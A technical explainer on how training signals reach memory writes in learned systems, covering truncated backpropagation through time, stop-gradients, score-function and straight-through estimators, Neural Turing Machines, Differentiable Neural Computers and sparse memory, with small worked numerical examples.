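# Gradient flow through differentiable and non-differentiable memory in learned agents

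## What it means for a learning signal to cross a memory

Many learned systems have a memory, where they store information to use later. A recurrent neural network, which takes in a sequence one element at a time, carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. A language-model agent, which is a language model that works in a loop of actions and observations, may keep a file of notes and search it days later. The writer is the part of the system that puts content into the memory, and the reader is the part that takes content out and uses it. They can be separate networks or the same network.

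The quality of a write becomes clear only when the memory is read. A note that leaves out a phone number does no harm until someone has to make the call. To improve the writer, training has to carry information from the read back to the computation that produced the write. Some memories pass back an exact derivative. In other systems, the designers cut the derivative off after a fixed distance to save computation. A plain-text memory has no derivative to pass, so designers either train the writer on rewards or do not train it to write for later use at all.

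The general problem of working out which earlier computations or actions should change because of a later loss or reward is called credit assignment. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and describe it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They distinguish temporal credit (which of many past decisions mattered) from structural credit (which of a network's parameters did). A bad write to memory raises both problems, because correcting it requires finding the step at which the writer went wrong and the parameters that caused the error.

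### Loss, gradient and backpropagation through time

A loss is a single number that measures how far a system's output is from the desired one. Its gradient consists of one derivative for each adjustable parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its derivative. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule backward from the loss, layer by layer. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, explain how backpropagation through time (BPTT) applies the same method to a network whose state persists over time. BPTT unrolls the network so that each time step becomes a layer, with the same weights in every layer, and then backpropagates through all the layers.

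The recursion inside it is short. Write sₜ for the state at step t, ℓₜ for the loss at that step, and δₜ for the derivative of the total loss with respect to sₜ. Then, in a lightly simplified version of the notation that Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, use,

δₜ = δₜ₊₁ · ∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ + ∂ℓₜ/∂sₜ

The last term is the state's effect on the loss at its own step. Its effect on every later loss comes in through δₜ₊₁.

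Full BPTT scales poorly to long sequences because the software must store every step's intermediate values until the backward pass, and the parameters cannot change until the whole sequence has run. Truncated BPTT cuts the sequence into stretches of L steps and drops the δₜ₊₁ term at the end of each stretch. The state usually carries across the cut, so information about the distant past can still reach later steps, and the network can learn to use it. However, a loss after the cut sends no gradient back to the steps that formed the state before it.

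Truncation can give the gradient estimate the wrong sign, as well as losing the faint, distant part of the signal. Tallec and Ollivier showed this with a chain of 23 units, in which one parameter raises the first unit's value through the ten nearest units and lowers it through the thirteen beyond them, whose influence arrives later and is larger in total. Truncated BPTT diverged with stretches of 10 and of 100 steps, although a signal needs only about 23 steps to travel the chain, and converged only at 200. Smaller learning steps would not have helped, because the sign was wrong. They designed this example to be hard, and their unbiased alternative brought only a small gain on ordinary text. In predicting the characters of the Penn Treebank, a standard set of English sentences, it scored 1.40 bits per character against 1.43 for plain truncation.

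A derivative can also shrink without being deliberately cut off. The recursion multiplies it by one factor ∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ for every step of delay. If each factor is 0.9, fifty steps leave about half a percent of the signal, and if each is 1.1, the signal grows more than a hundredfold. Lipton and colleagues describe these vanishing and exploding gradients. They also describe one remedy for vanishing gradients, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997, whose memory cell has a recurrent connection with a fixed weight of one.

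### The chain rule across a write

Now put an explicit memory M between a writer with parameters θ, which writes at step s, and a reader, which reads at a later step t and incurs the loss Lₜ. The derivative dLₜ/dθ contains this product:

∂Lₜ/∂readₜ · ∂readₜ/∂M · ∂M/∂writeₛ · ∂writeₛ/∂θ

From left to right, the factors measure how the retrieved value affects the loss, how the memory's contents affect the retrieved value, how the write affects those contents (after any changes between the write and the read), and how the writer's parameters affect the write. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, no matter how unhelpful the write was to the reader.

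A differentiable memory is one whose reads and writes are smooth functions, so that all four factors exist. One way to make a read smooth is to take a weighted average of all the rows of a memory matrix, as *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) does. The derivative of such a read with respect to row i is that row's weight.

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. JAX, a numerical library for machine learning, has a built-in function for it. Applied to the contents of a memory, a stop-gradient sets the factor ∂M/∂writeₛ to zero, while the reader receives the same numbers as before. Truncated BPTT amounts to a stop-gradient on the state at every L-th step. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) call the resulting update a semi-gradient,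 because it differentiates only some occurrences of the model. This update is not the gradient of the original loss and may not be the gradient of any loss, which is a reason for care but does not prove that it does harm. For MeanFlow, an objective for training fast generative models, they show that training with the stop-gradient has the correct solution as its only resting point, and that this no longer holds without the stop-gradient.

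Hard selection blocks the gradient when memory is read. Suppose a reader scores three records 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4 and takes the highest. Raising the second score to 1.95 changes nothing, but raising it to 2.11 replaces the first record with the second. The derivative of the retrieved value with respect to the scores is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, give this discontinuity as the reason ordinary selection of the k best items rules out end-to-end training, and offer a smoothed version. This is a practical problem in systems that retrieve documents for a language model. *Gumbel Reranking* (2025) explains that the language model's loss is available during training, but the selection step keeps it from reaching the component that ranked the documents.

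No derivative reaches the choice of record, but one can reach whatever computed the record's content if that content is a vector the software can still trace back to the writer. Often no such trace exists because the system computed and stored the vectors long before retrieving them.

When the memory is text, the product fails at the write. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then samples one token and stores it. The probabilities vary smoothly with the model's parameters, but tokens are discrete, so ∂writeₛ/∂θ is zero or undefined. The stored text also cannot change by a small amount, which ∂readₜ/∂M would require. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, say that stochastic networks rarely used categorical variables because it was not possible to backpropagate through samples. *Credit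 Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) adopts the convention that the gradient of any sampling operation is 0.

A discrete store is a memory of separate items through which nobody computes a derivative. Examples are text files, databases of records, and collections of vectors searched by nearest neighbour. Surveys of agent memory tend to make a different distinction. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates explicit text from latent memory, which a model carries in internal representations such as activations and embeddings. *The Latent Space* (2026) lists as a drawback of token-based memory that discrete sequences prevent gradient-based optimization. The two distinctions often coincide, but a cache of activations with a stop-gradient on it is latent and passes no derivative.

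### A memory of one number

The smallest possible memory holds a single number. The writer receives x = 2 and stores m = u·x with u = 0.5, so m = 1. The reader outputs r·m with r = 1.5, so the output is 1.5. The target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(1.5 − 3)² = 1.125.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −1.5. Multiplying it by m gives the reader's derivative, dL/dr = −1.5. Multiplying it instead by r gives the derivative with respect to the memory, and multiplying that by x gives the writer's derivative, dL/du = −1.5 · 1.5 · 2 = −4.5. Both derivatives are negative, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 raises u to 0.95 and r to 1.65. The output is then 3.135 and the loss about 0.009.

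A stop-gradient on m leaves the output, the loss and dL/dr unchanged but sets dL/du to 0. The same step now leaves u at 0.5 and reduces the loss only to 0.91. Further steps move r toward 3, where the loss is 0, so the reader adapts to whatever the writer stored while u stays at 0.5.

Here training the reader alone is enough, but only because the write stores the necessary information. If u were 0, the memory would hold 0 for every input, and no value of r could produce an output of 3. The gradient dL/dr would also be 0, so training would stall. Without the stop-gradient, dL/du at u = 0 is −9, and one step of size 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 2.7.

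When writer and reader share weights, as they do in a recurrent network, a stop-gradient on the memory does not freeze the writer. Suppose one weight w = 1 does both jobs, so that m = w·x = 2 and the output is w·m = 2. The full derivative is −4. With a stop-gradient on m, it is −2, the part that comes from using w to read. Updating w to improve reading also changes the next write, but this change is not optimized for what comes later and may help or hurt.

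### A memory of one bit

Now the memory holds a single bit b. The writer has one parameter, a logit a, and stores a 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is 0.5 at a = 0. The reader outputs r·b, again with r = 1.5 and target 3. The loss is 1.125 if the bit is 1 and 4.5 if it is 0.

The writer can produce the bit by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and storing a 1 if the number falls below p. For any given draw, a slight change in a almost never flips the bit. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) write in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that such hard binary units have a derivative of 0 almost everywhere, so gradients can never flow through them.

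The average loss, however, is a smooth function of a. It equals p · 1.125 + (1 − p) · 4.5, and its derivative with respect to a is p(1 − p)(1.125 − 4.5) = −0.84. The derivative is negative, so raising a, which makes storing a 1 more likely, lowers the average loss. This gradient is difficult to estimate because each trial shows only one of the two outcomes.

The score-function estimate, also known as REINFORCE, does this by weighting the sampled action with the loss that followed. It rests on an identity that Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive in two lines from the fact that the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p:

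d/dθ E[L] = E[L · d log p(b; θ)/dθ]

For a bit with logit a, the derivative of the log-probability is b − p, so the estimate from a single trial is (b − p) · L. Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average. In the example, it is 0.5 · 1.125 = +0.56 when the bit is 1 and −0.5 · 4.5 = −2.25 when the bit is 0. Their mean is the correct gradient, −0.84, but neither estimate is close to it and the first has the wrong sign. Because both losses are positive, each update lowers the probability of whichever value the writer stored. The reduction is larger for a stored 0, but this difference only becomes clear over many trials.

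Subtracting a baseline, a constant that represents the typical loss, removes most of this noise without changing the average. Here the mean loss is 2.81.

| Stored bit | Output | Loss | Single-trial estimate | Estimate with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 | +0.56 | −0.84 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −2.25 | −0.84 |

Both trials now give the exact gradient. So neat a result needs a single bit and a reader without randomness. (At other values of p the best baseline is not the plain mean but (1 − p) times the loss after a 1 plus p times the loss after a 0.)

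A discrete store blocks the derivative, but credit can still reach the write through a score-function estimate. Schulman and colleagues point out that this estimate needs only sampled values of the loss. It works even when the loss is discontinuous, the stored variable is discrete, and the behavior of the environment between write and read is unknown. A derivative through the memory requires every step between write and read to be smooth and known, but it gives a direction for each number in the write. The score-function estimate can only make the whole sampled write more or less probable. Its variance is also usually higher, and often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables.

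That growth matters for long runs. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to manage memory, models an episode with K memory operations whose contributions to the final reward add up, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An ordinary policy gradient (the score-function estimate applied to an agent's actions) weights every operation by the final reward minus a baseline, so with fifty operations only a fiftieth of the variance in that weight comes from the operation being judged.

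Some methods compromise between the two routes. The straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues credit to Geoffrey Hinton, backpropagates through the hard threshold as if it were the identity function. In the one-bit example, it gives −2.25 after a 1 and −4.5 after a 0. Both estimates have the right sign, but on average they are several times too large. Jang and colleagues replace the discrete sample during training with a smooth one, the Gumbel-Softmax, and gradually sharpen it until it is nearly discrete. Both methods need a reader that is differentiable with respect to what it reads, so neither helps when the agent writes to a search engine or a file system and gets back a tool's reply.

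### Reader, writer and delay

A later loss can train a memory's reader without training its writer, as in the stop-gradient example. The reverse is also possible. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) describes a language-model agent with a memory bank, a persistent collection of records. At every step the agent reads a context from the bank, acts, and appends an entry summarizing what it saw and did. A single reward arrives at the end. The language model that reads and acts is fixed, so any learning has to happen in how the system handles the memory. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) reports that two earlier systems, Memory-R1 and MEM1, learn to manage their memories from the accuracy of the final answer. Later success changes how these two systems write, even though no derivative passes through their stored text.

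The credit horizon of a training procedure is the longest delay between a write to memory and a later loss or reward at which the procedure still adjusts the writer in response. Under truncated BPTT, the truncation length sets an upper limit on the horizon. Under reinforcement learning, the horizon depends on which later rewards the trainers count toward an action. Myopic training has the shortest horizon, since it adjusts each step only for that step's own loss.

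How far back a system can remember does not determine its credit horizon. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, used two simulated mazes to separate memory from credit assignment. In the passive maze, the agent sees a cue at the start and has to recall it at a distant junction. In the active maze, it must first go and look at the cue, a detour that brings no reward until the junction. Transformers, networks that process a long window of past inputs, let agents recall observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. The paper defines a task's credit assignment length as the number of steps before the better action begins to earn more reward than the alternatives. If the training procedure's credit horizon is shorter than that, the writer gets no training on the cases where its writes matter late.

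Agents with text memories soon run into this limit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) describes a memory action that looks useless at turn 5 but proves critical at turn 25, and judges that such spans far exceed the lookahead of current methods. The limit can also come from a design decision. The memory manager in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) learns from reward, but its update rule credits a maintenance action only with the reward of the current task. If tidying a record helps in the next task, the tidying gets no credit for it. Showing the manager how large its memory has become can improve its later decisions, but it doesn't supply the missing credit across tasks. If the boundary between an agent and its environment is drawn where credit assignment stops, the end of a task would be one candidate for that boundary.

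## Neural Turing Machines and Differentiable Neural Computers: memory trained from end to end

In a Neural Turing Machine (NTM), none of the four derivatives that link a writer to a later loss is zero by construction. Graves and colleagues made every memory operation differentiable so that BPTT could train writing and reading together from the output error alone.

An NTM consists of a neural network, called the controller, and a matrix of numbers that serves as its memory. In all the 2014 experiments, the matrix had 128 rows of 20 numbers. At every time step, the controller receives an input, produces an output and operates its read and write heads. A head is a set of controller outputs that determine which rows to act on and, for a write head, what to write there. An NTM head has a weight on every row, usually with most of the total on one row, whereas the head of an ordinary Turing machine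 sits on one cell of a tape.

### Reading, erasing and adding

The weights of a read head are non-negative and sum to 1. Writing Mₜ(i) for row i at step t and wₜ(i) for its weight, the head returns the average

rₜ = Σᵢ wₜ(i) Mₜ(i)

The derivative of a read with respect to each memory row is that row's weight. The read can also be differentiated with respect to each weight, which gives the row itself, so training can move the head toward rows whose contents would have reduced the loss.

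A write has two parts. The write head first erases, using a vector eₜ with entries between 0 and 1, and then adds a vector aₜ:

Mₜ(i) = Mₜ₋₁(i) ∘ (1 − wₜ(i) eₜ) + wₜ(i) aₜ

Here wₜ(i) is the write head's weight on row i, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A stored number is completely erased only if both the weight and the erase entry are 1. The derivative of the new row is wₜ(i) with respect to the add vector, −wₜ(i) Mₜ₋₁(i) with respect to the erase vector, and 1 − wₜ(i) eₜ with respect to the old row. The derivative with respect to the old row matters most over long delays.

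### Choosing the rows

Each head computes its weights in four steps. The controller supplies a key k to search for, a key strength β, a gate g, shift weights s and a sharpening exponent γ. K is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

| Step | Result | Derivatives it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Content lookup | wᶜ(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)]) | β wᶜ(i)(1 − wᶜ(i)) for the row's own similarity, −β wᶜ(i) wᶜ(j) for another row's |
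| Interpolation | wᵍ(i) = g wᶜ(i) + (1 − g) wₜ₋₁(i) | g for the lookup, 1 − g for the head's previous weight |
| Shift | w̃(i) = Σⱼ wᵍ(j) s(i − j) | s(i − j) for the weight on row j, wᵍ(j) for the shift |
| Sharpening | w(i) = w̃(i)ᵞ / Σⱼ w̃(j)ᵞ | γ w(i)(1 − w(i)) / w̃(i) for the row's own shifted weight |

Content lookup is a smooth version of picking the best match. If the earlier scores of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4 are now values of β times the similarity, the three rows get weights of 0.500, 0.409 and 0.091. Raising the second score to 1.95 raises its weight from 0.409 to 0.421, whereas the same change had no effect under hard selection.

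Interpolation lets a head keep its previous position instead of using the lookup. The shift then moves it to a neighboring row, which is how an NTM steps through a list. Shifts also blur the focus. If a head puts weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on moving back, staying and moving forward, a focus on one row spreads over three, and after twenty steps the largest weight is about 0.2. Sharpening counteracts this. With γ = 3, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.002, 0.996 and 0.002.

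### From the answer back to the write

Suppose a write head adds the vector aₛ at step s, and a read at step t leads to the loss Lₜ. With vₜ(i) for the read weights, the part of the gradient that passes through the stored contents is

∂Lₜ/∂aₛ = Σᵢ wₛ(i) · ∏ₖ (1 − wₖ(i) eₖ) · vₜ(i) · ∂Lₜ/∂rₜ

The product ∏ₖ covers every write made after step s and before the read. If those writes leave the row alone, each factor is close to 1 and the delay itself barely reduces the gradient. For example, if the original write had a weight of 0.95, the read has a weight of 0.9, and each of fifty writes in between touches the row with a weight of 0.001 and erases fully, the add vector receives 0.95 · 0.999⁵⁰ · 0.9, or about 81 percent, of the gradient at the read. A recurrent network that loses a tenth of the signal at each step would keep only half a percent after fifty steps. One deliberate overwrite with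 a weight of 0.9 would reduce the 81 percent to 8, which is appropriate because it also erases most of the content.

Gradient also reaches a write by a second path, through the addressing. A row's contents affect its similarity to later keys, so the gradient from a later loss can also adjust a write to make it easier or harder to find. The controller's hidden layers receive gradient from other sources as well, but the layer that computes the add vector affects only the memory, so it learns only from losses that come after a read.

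### Copying and sorting

In the copying task, Graves and colleagues gave a network between 1 and 20 random eight-bit vectors and a delimiter, then required it to output the same sequence with no further input. An NTM with a simple feedforward controller had about 17,000 parameters and learned much faster than an LSTM with 1.35 million. On sequences longer than those in training, the LSTM broke down soon after length 20, while the NTM made very few mistakes at 30 and 50. At 120, the NTM's main error was to output one vector twice, which put all the later ones one place behind. Plots of the weights for one test sequence show that the network writes each vector to the next row, returns to the first and reads the rows in order. Beyond 128 vectors, the head would wrap around and overwrite the first rows.

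Janez Aleš repeated the experiment with the same architecture in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (2016) and got a cleaner result. Only 36 of 10,000 test sequences of length 120 contained an error, and none had more than one wrong bit.

A sorting task gave an early sign that a network can learn to arrange its writes for later use. The network receives 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and must return the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves and colleagues found that the row where the network stored each vector closely matched a linear function of the vector's priority. The network sorted the vectors as it wrote them, then read the rows in sequence to produce its output.

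### A key stored for a question not yet asked

Associative recall is the clearest case. The input is a list of two to six items, each made of three six-bit vectors, with a delimiter between items. One item then appears again as a query, and the network must output the item that came after it in the list. The NTM got close to zero error within about 30,000 episodes, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. With a feedforward controller, the NTM was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training.

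Graves and colleagues examined the memory of a trained network during one test episode. Besides the items they expected to find, the network had written a different vector at each delimiter, when there was no new data to store. Each vector was a compressed version of the item that had just ended. When the query arrived, the controller compressed the query item in the same way, used the result as a lookup key to find the matching row, and shifted one row forward, where the next item was stored.

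The compressed vector is never part of an answer. It is used only to locate its item when a query is about that item, and no loss at the delimiter rewards storing it. Because the head shifts to another row before reading, hardly any gradient can reach the vector through the contents that are read. The training signal must have come mainly through addressing, from the error in the answer back to the match between the query's key and the stored vector. This is direct evidence that a later loss can shape a write.

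This evidence comes from one network and one episode, and Graves and colleagues ran no control in which they blocked the gradient at the memory and checked whether the compressed keys still appeared. The NTM's structure partly makes up for the missing control, because with the gradient blocked, the layer that produces the add vector would have stayed at its random starting values. A random layer might still store something that a trained lookup could use, but training would not have pushed it toward a representation that works as an index.

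### What the Differentiable Neural Computer adds

Two years later, the same group at Google DeepMind published a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC). In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) describe three weaknesses in how the NTM addresses its memory matrix. It stores sequences in blocks of consecutive rows but has no mechanism to prevent those blocks from overlapping. It cannot release a row for reuse. When the write head jumps to a distant row, the NTM keeps no record of which writes came before the jump and which came after.

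The DNC therefore tracks how full each row is, with a usage value u between 0 and 1. Usage rises with every write:

uₜ = (uₜ₋₁ + wₜ₋₁ − uₜ₋₁ ∘ wₜ₋₁) ∘ ψₜ

Here wₜ₋₁ are the write weights from the previous step. The retention factor ψₜ is 1 for a row that the controller keeps and falls toward 0 if the controller opens a "free gate" after reading it. To find space, the DNC sorts the rows from least to most used. Each row's allocation weight is (1 − u) multiplied by the usages of all the rows before it. Three rows with usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all of a new write goes to the least used row.

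The controller can write to a newly allocated row, to a row it finds by content, or to a mixture of the two. A write gate scales the write. When the gate is zero, the memory matrix doesn't change, so the gradient to earlier writes passes through that step without loss. In one demonstration, the network had to copy ten short sequences, fifty vectors in all, with a memory of ten rows. It learned to free each row as soon as it had read it and to write the next sequence in the freed rows.

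For the order of writes there is a link matrix L, whose entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if row i was the next one written after row j. Its update is smooth too:

Lₜ(i, j) = (1 − wₜ(i) − wₜ(j)) Lₜ₋₁(i, j) + wₜ(i) pₜ₋₁(j)

The vector p records which row the network wrote last. Multiplying a head's read weights by L moves its focus to the row the network wrote next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it to the row written before. At each step, a read head blends these two moves with a content lookup.

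Sorting the rows by usage makes the allocation weights jump when the order changes. Suppose two rows have usages of 0.30 and 0.31 and all the others are full. The first row gets an allocation weight of 0.70 and the second gets 0.30 · 0.69, about 0.21. If the second row's usage drops to 0.29, their order reverses and its weight jumps to 0.71. Graves and colleagues compute gradients as if the order were fixed and ignore the jumps, because "they do not seem to be relevant to learning". The gradient still flows through the usage values but doesn't account for changes in the order, so the memory they call differentiable throughout has a small discrete part.

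### Graphs and blocks

In the graph experiments, the DNC received a network's labeled connections one at a time in random order, followed by a question about the network, so it had to store the graph before knowing the question. Training on all of these tasks depended on a curriculum of gradually harder lessons. When following a given route, the DNC averaged 98.8 percent accuracy on the hardest lesson after about a million training examples. The best LSTM reached 37 percent on the easiest lesson after almost two million. The DNC trained on random graphs and was then tested on real or invented ones without retraining. It followed seven-step routes on a map of the London Underground with 98.8 percent accuracy and inferred four-step family relations with 81.8 percent, but found four-step shortest paths with only 55.3 percent.

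The DNC also did well on bAbI, a set of 20 types of artificial question about very short stories. The best network had an average error of 3.8 percent and failed 2 of the 20 types. The previous best single model trained jointly on all the types had an average error of 7.5 percent and failed 6.

The block puzzle, Mini-SHRDLU, uses reinforcement learning. The network sees numbered blocks on a three-by-three board and receives up to ten goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". A cue then indicates which goal to carry out. The reward depends on how many of that goal's constraints the board satisfies, and it has no derivative with respect to the moves. Graves and colleagues therefore used a policy gradient, a score-function estimate that doesn't require this derivative. Inside the network, the log-probability of each move still has an exact derivative, which BPTT carries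 back through the memory to the steps where the network stored the goals. With twenty training runs per model, only DNC runs completed the curriculum.

Graves and colleagues then examined the memory just after the network had written a goal, up to about 60 steps before it could make a move. A linear classifier could predict the network's first move from the stored vectors with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent from the frequency of each move alone. They conclude that the network had already formed a plan and stored it in memory. The 17 percent baseline is weak, however, because the network can see the board throughout, and a classifier given the raw board and constraints might also beat it by a wide margin. They also did not alter the stored vectors to see whether the move changed. The result does show that the network wrote more than a neutral transcript of the goals, in a form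 that suited the later action.

### Cost and failed runs

Because reads and writes are smooth, each one touches every row, so computing time grows with the size of the memory even when a head's focus is narrow. A plain implementation of BPTT also keeps a full copy of the memory for every step. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) measured the consequences for an NTM trained on sequences of 100 steps. The NTM needed about 30 MiB with 64 rows and 29 GiB with 64,000. At a million rows, a single forward and backward pass took 12 seconds. The DNC's link matrix grows with the square of the number of rows, and Rae and colleagues ran out of physical memory soon after 2,048 rows. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) addresses the same problem with a slimmer memory that keeps only content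 lookup.

Training is also unreliable. In the 2014 experiments, Graves and colleagues clipped every component of the gradient to the range from −10 to 10, and the DNC's training used a similar limit. Sharpening is especially fragile because raising small weights to a large power can round them all to zero, which makes the next operation divide by zero. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, fix this by doing the calculation with logarithms. They then trained NTMs on six algorithmic tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, running each task ten times from different random starting values. On inputs of 41 to 120 symbols, every task had at least one perfect run, but only 35 percent of all runs were perfect. The average accuracy was 0.97, so most of the others fell just short.

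Success also depends on the task. Castellini (2019), in *Learning Numeracy*, trained NTMs to add and multiply binary numbers of up to eight bits. The version with a feedforward controller generalized to longer numbers far better than an LSTM on addition, but the LSTM reached a lower training error on multiplication. Gradients flow from the answer back to every memory write, so an NTM can learn a good way to use its memory, but gradient descent does not always find one.

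### Touching only a few rows

Rae and colleagues eliminated most of the computation and memory use with Sparse Access Memory (SAM). A SAM head uses a nearest-neighbor index to find and read only the few rows closest to its key, typically four or eight. It writes only to rows it has just read or to the least recently used row. Since each step changes few rows, SAM stores the changes instead of copying the whole memory. During the backward pass, it undoes them one at a time to restore the state needed for each step's gradient. Training over 100 steps with 64,000 rows used 7.8 MiB of memory instead of 29 GiB, and a pass with a million rows took 7 milliseconds.

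SAM's gradient has gaps that the NTM's does not. The index is a fixed function that passes no derivative, and unselected rows receive zero gradient. If the search misses a record that would have helped, that record gets no correction from that read. This is a milder form of hard selection, because the selected rows still pass a full gradient back to whatever wrote them. The gaps did little harm in practice, as SAM learned copying about as quickly as the dense models and associative recall and sorting faster.

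The savings allowed much longer training sequences. On associative recall, SAM progressed to sequences of more than 4,000 steps with a memory of two million rows, and Rae and colleagues backpropagated through them without truncation. They also built a sparse DNC but, to simplify the implementation, passed no gradient through its link matrices, so an error in following a link could not affect how the model learned to place earlier writes. That version still solved 19 of the 20 bAbI tasks, the best result they knew of at the time. Apparently, a differentiable memory does not need gradients through every path. They also mention training discrete head positions by reinforcement learning as another way to avoid accessing every row.

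### Later forms of the design

Few systems now use an NTM or a DNC as originally published. *Hebbian Memory-Augmented Recurrent Networks* (2025) repeats the usual criticisms that they require a lot of computation and are hard to train. Some successors keep the memory matrix but do not train its use end to end. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) makes every memory access discrete and trains the choice of access as a classification problem. This makes training easy but requires examples of correct memory use, whereas the NTM learned its compressed keys from the answers alone. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) goes further and specifies its modules by hand.

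Faria and Candido Junior's parallelizable NTM stays differentiable but simplifies the addressing. Its heads can only shift, and the controls depend on the current input, not on what the memory contains. The steps can therefore run in parallel, which makes the model 3.6 to 18.5 times faster than an NTM, with the largest gains on long inputs. It generalized perfectly in 55 percent of runs, although its failures were worse. Removing content lookup also removes the second gradient path, so a later loss can no longer adjust a write so that a search will find it, and an index like the one in associative recall would have no purpose.

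Differentiable memory has had more success inside other architectures. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) argues that a Transformer layer is equivalent to a DNC without the recurrent controller, erasing, links or shifts. The layer adds a key and a value to its memory for each input and retrieves them by smooth content lookup.

*DRAM* (Zhao, Shan and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to the original. It attaches a fixed-size memory matrix to a pretrained robot controller. For each camera frame, the module reads from the matrix and then writes to it, partly replacing the value stored under a key with a new one, much like the NTM's erase and add. The module is trained only on how well the robot's actions match human demonstrations, with no separate loss for good storage, and the gradient passes through the reads, the gates and the writes. Zhao and colleagues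 freeze the large vision and language model that supplies the features, because they expect backpropagating through both it and the memory to be brittle. The loss on later actions therefore trains how the module stores features, but not the features themselves.

On nine simulated two-armed tasks that require memory, the robot succeeded 57.8 percent of the time, against 42 percent for the best earlier system and 10.4 percent for the same base model without the memory. The figures for earlier systems come from different training and test protocols, so that comparison is loose. A multi-stage task on a real robot gives a cleaner comparison, with success rising from 0 to 85 percent over 20 trials each. Zhao and colleagues train the module with truncated BPTT, one window of frames at a time, and the memory needed for training still grows with the window's length.

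### The end of the episode

Graves and colleagues reset the memory's contents at the start of every input sequence, as did Castellini. DRAM also resets between episodes. The DNC's gradients covered one episode at a time. *The Coordinate System Problem in Persistent Structural Memory for Neural Architectures* (2026) notes that the DNC's record of write order belongs to a single episode and does not persist across tasks. *Neurons Are All You Need* (2026) calls the NTM's matrix a temporary scratchpad.

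Resetting the memory between episodes removes both the stored values and the gradient, whereas truncated BPTT cuts only the gradient. The credit horizon therefore can't be longer than the episode, even when the memory is differentiable. In a copy task with at most 20 vectors, the longest episode lasts 41 steps and the network outputs each vector 21 steps after storing it, so training never covers a longer delay.

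The writes stayed useful well past this limit. When the NTM copied 120 vectors, each had to stay in memory for 121 steps. Rae and colleagues trained SAM on associative recall with sequences of length up to 10,000 and found that it still worked at 200,000. In both cases the network had learned a procedure that does not depend on length, and the longer problems were the same kind as those in training.

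Memories like these may not generalize to a different use. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) argues that they learn to associate whatever helped with the training task, and that these associations may be of little help to an agent that gathers experience with no single task in mind. Its example is an agent that has slipped on some stairs. A memory trained on question answering would connect stairs with slipping only if a question in the training data linked the two.

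## Transformers that pass state between segments: where backpropagation is cut

The NTM's memory lasted for one short episode. A language model trained on books must handle sequences of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, usually too many to process in one pass. A transformer's self-attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Researchers therefore split the text into fixed-length segments and train on one segment at a time. As *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) points out, this keeps the model from capturing dependencies that reach beyond a segment.

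Passing a state from each segment to the next restores some of the missing context. Backpropagating through that state takes a lot of memory, because the earlier segments' intermediate values have to be stored. Most designs pass the state forward but cut the gradient somewhere, which is truncated BPTT in practice.

### What a cut after three steps removes

Take a memory that holds one number, loses a tenth of it at each step and adds whatever the writer puts in:

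mₜ = 0.9 · mₜ₋₁ + u · xₜ

The memory starts at 0, and the loss depends on m₁₀. If every x is 1, the derivative of m₁₀ with respect to u is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51. Truncation to three steps treats m₇ as a constant and gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, or 42 percent of the full value. The truncated derivative still has the correct sign, so u moves in the right direction but more slowly.

If x is 1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards, the full derivative is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 and the truncated derivative is 0. The loss at step 10 therefore provides no gradient for correcting u, however badly u is set.

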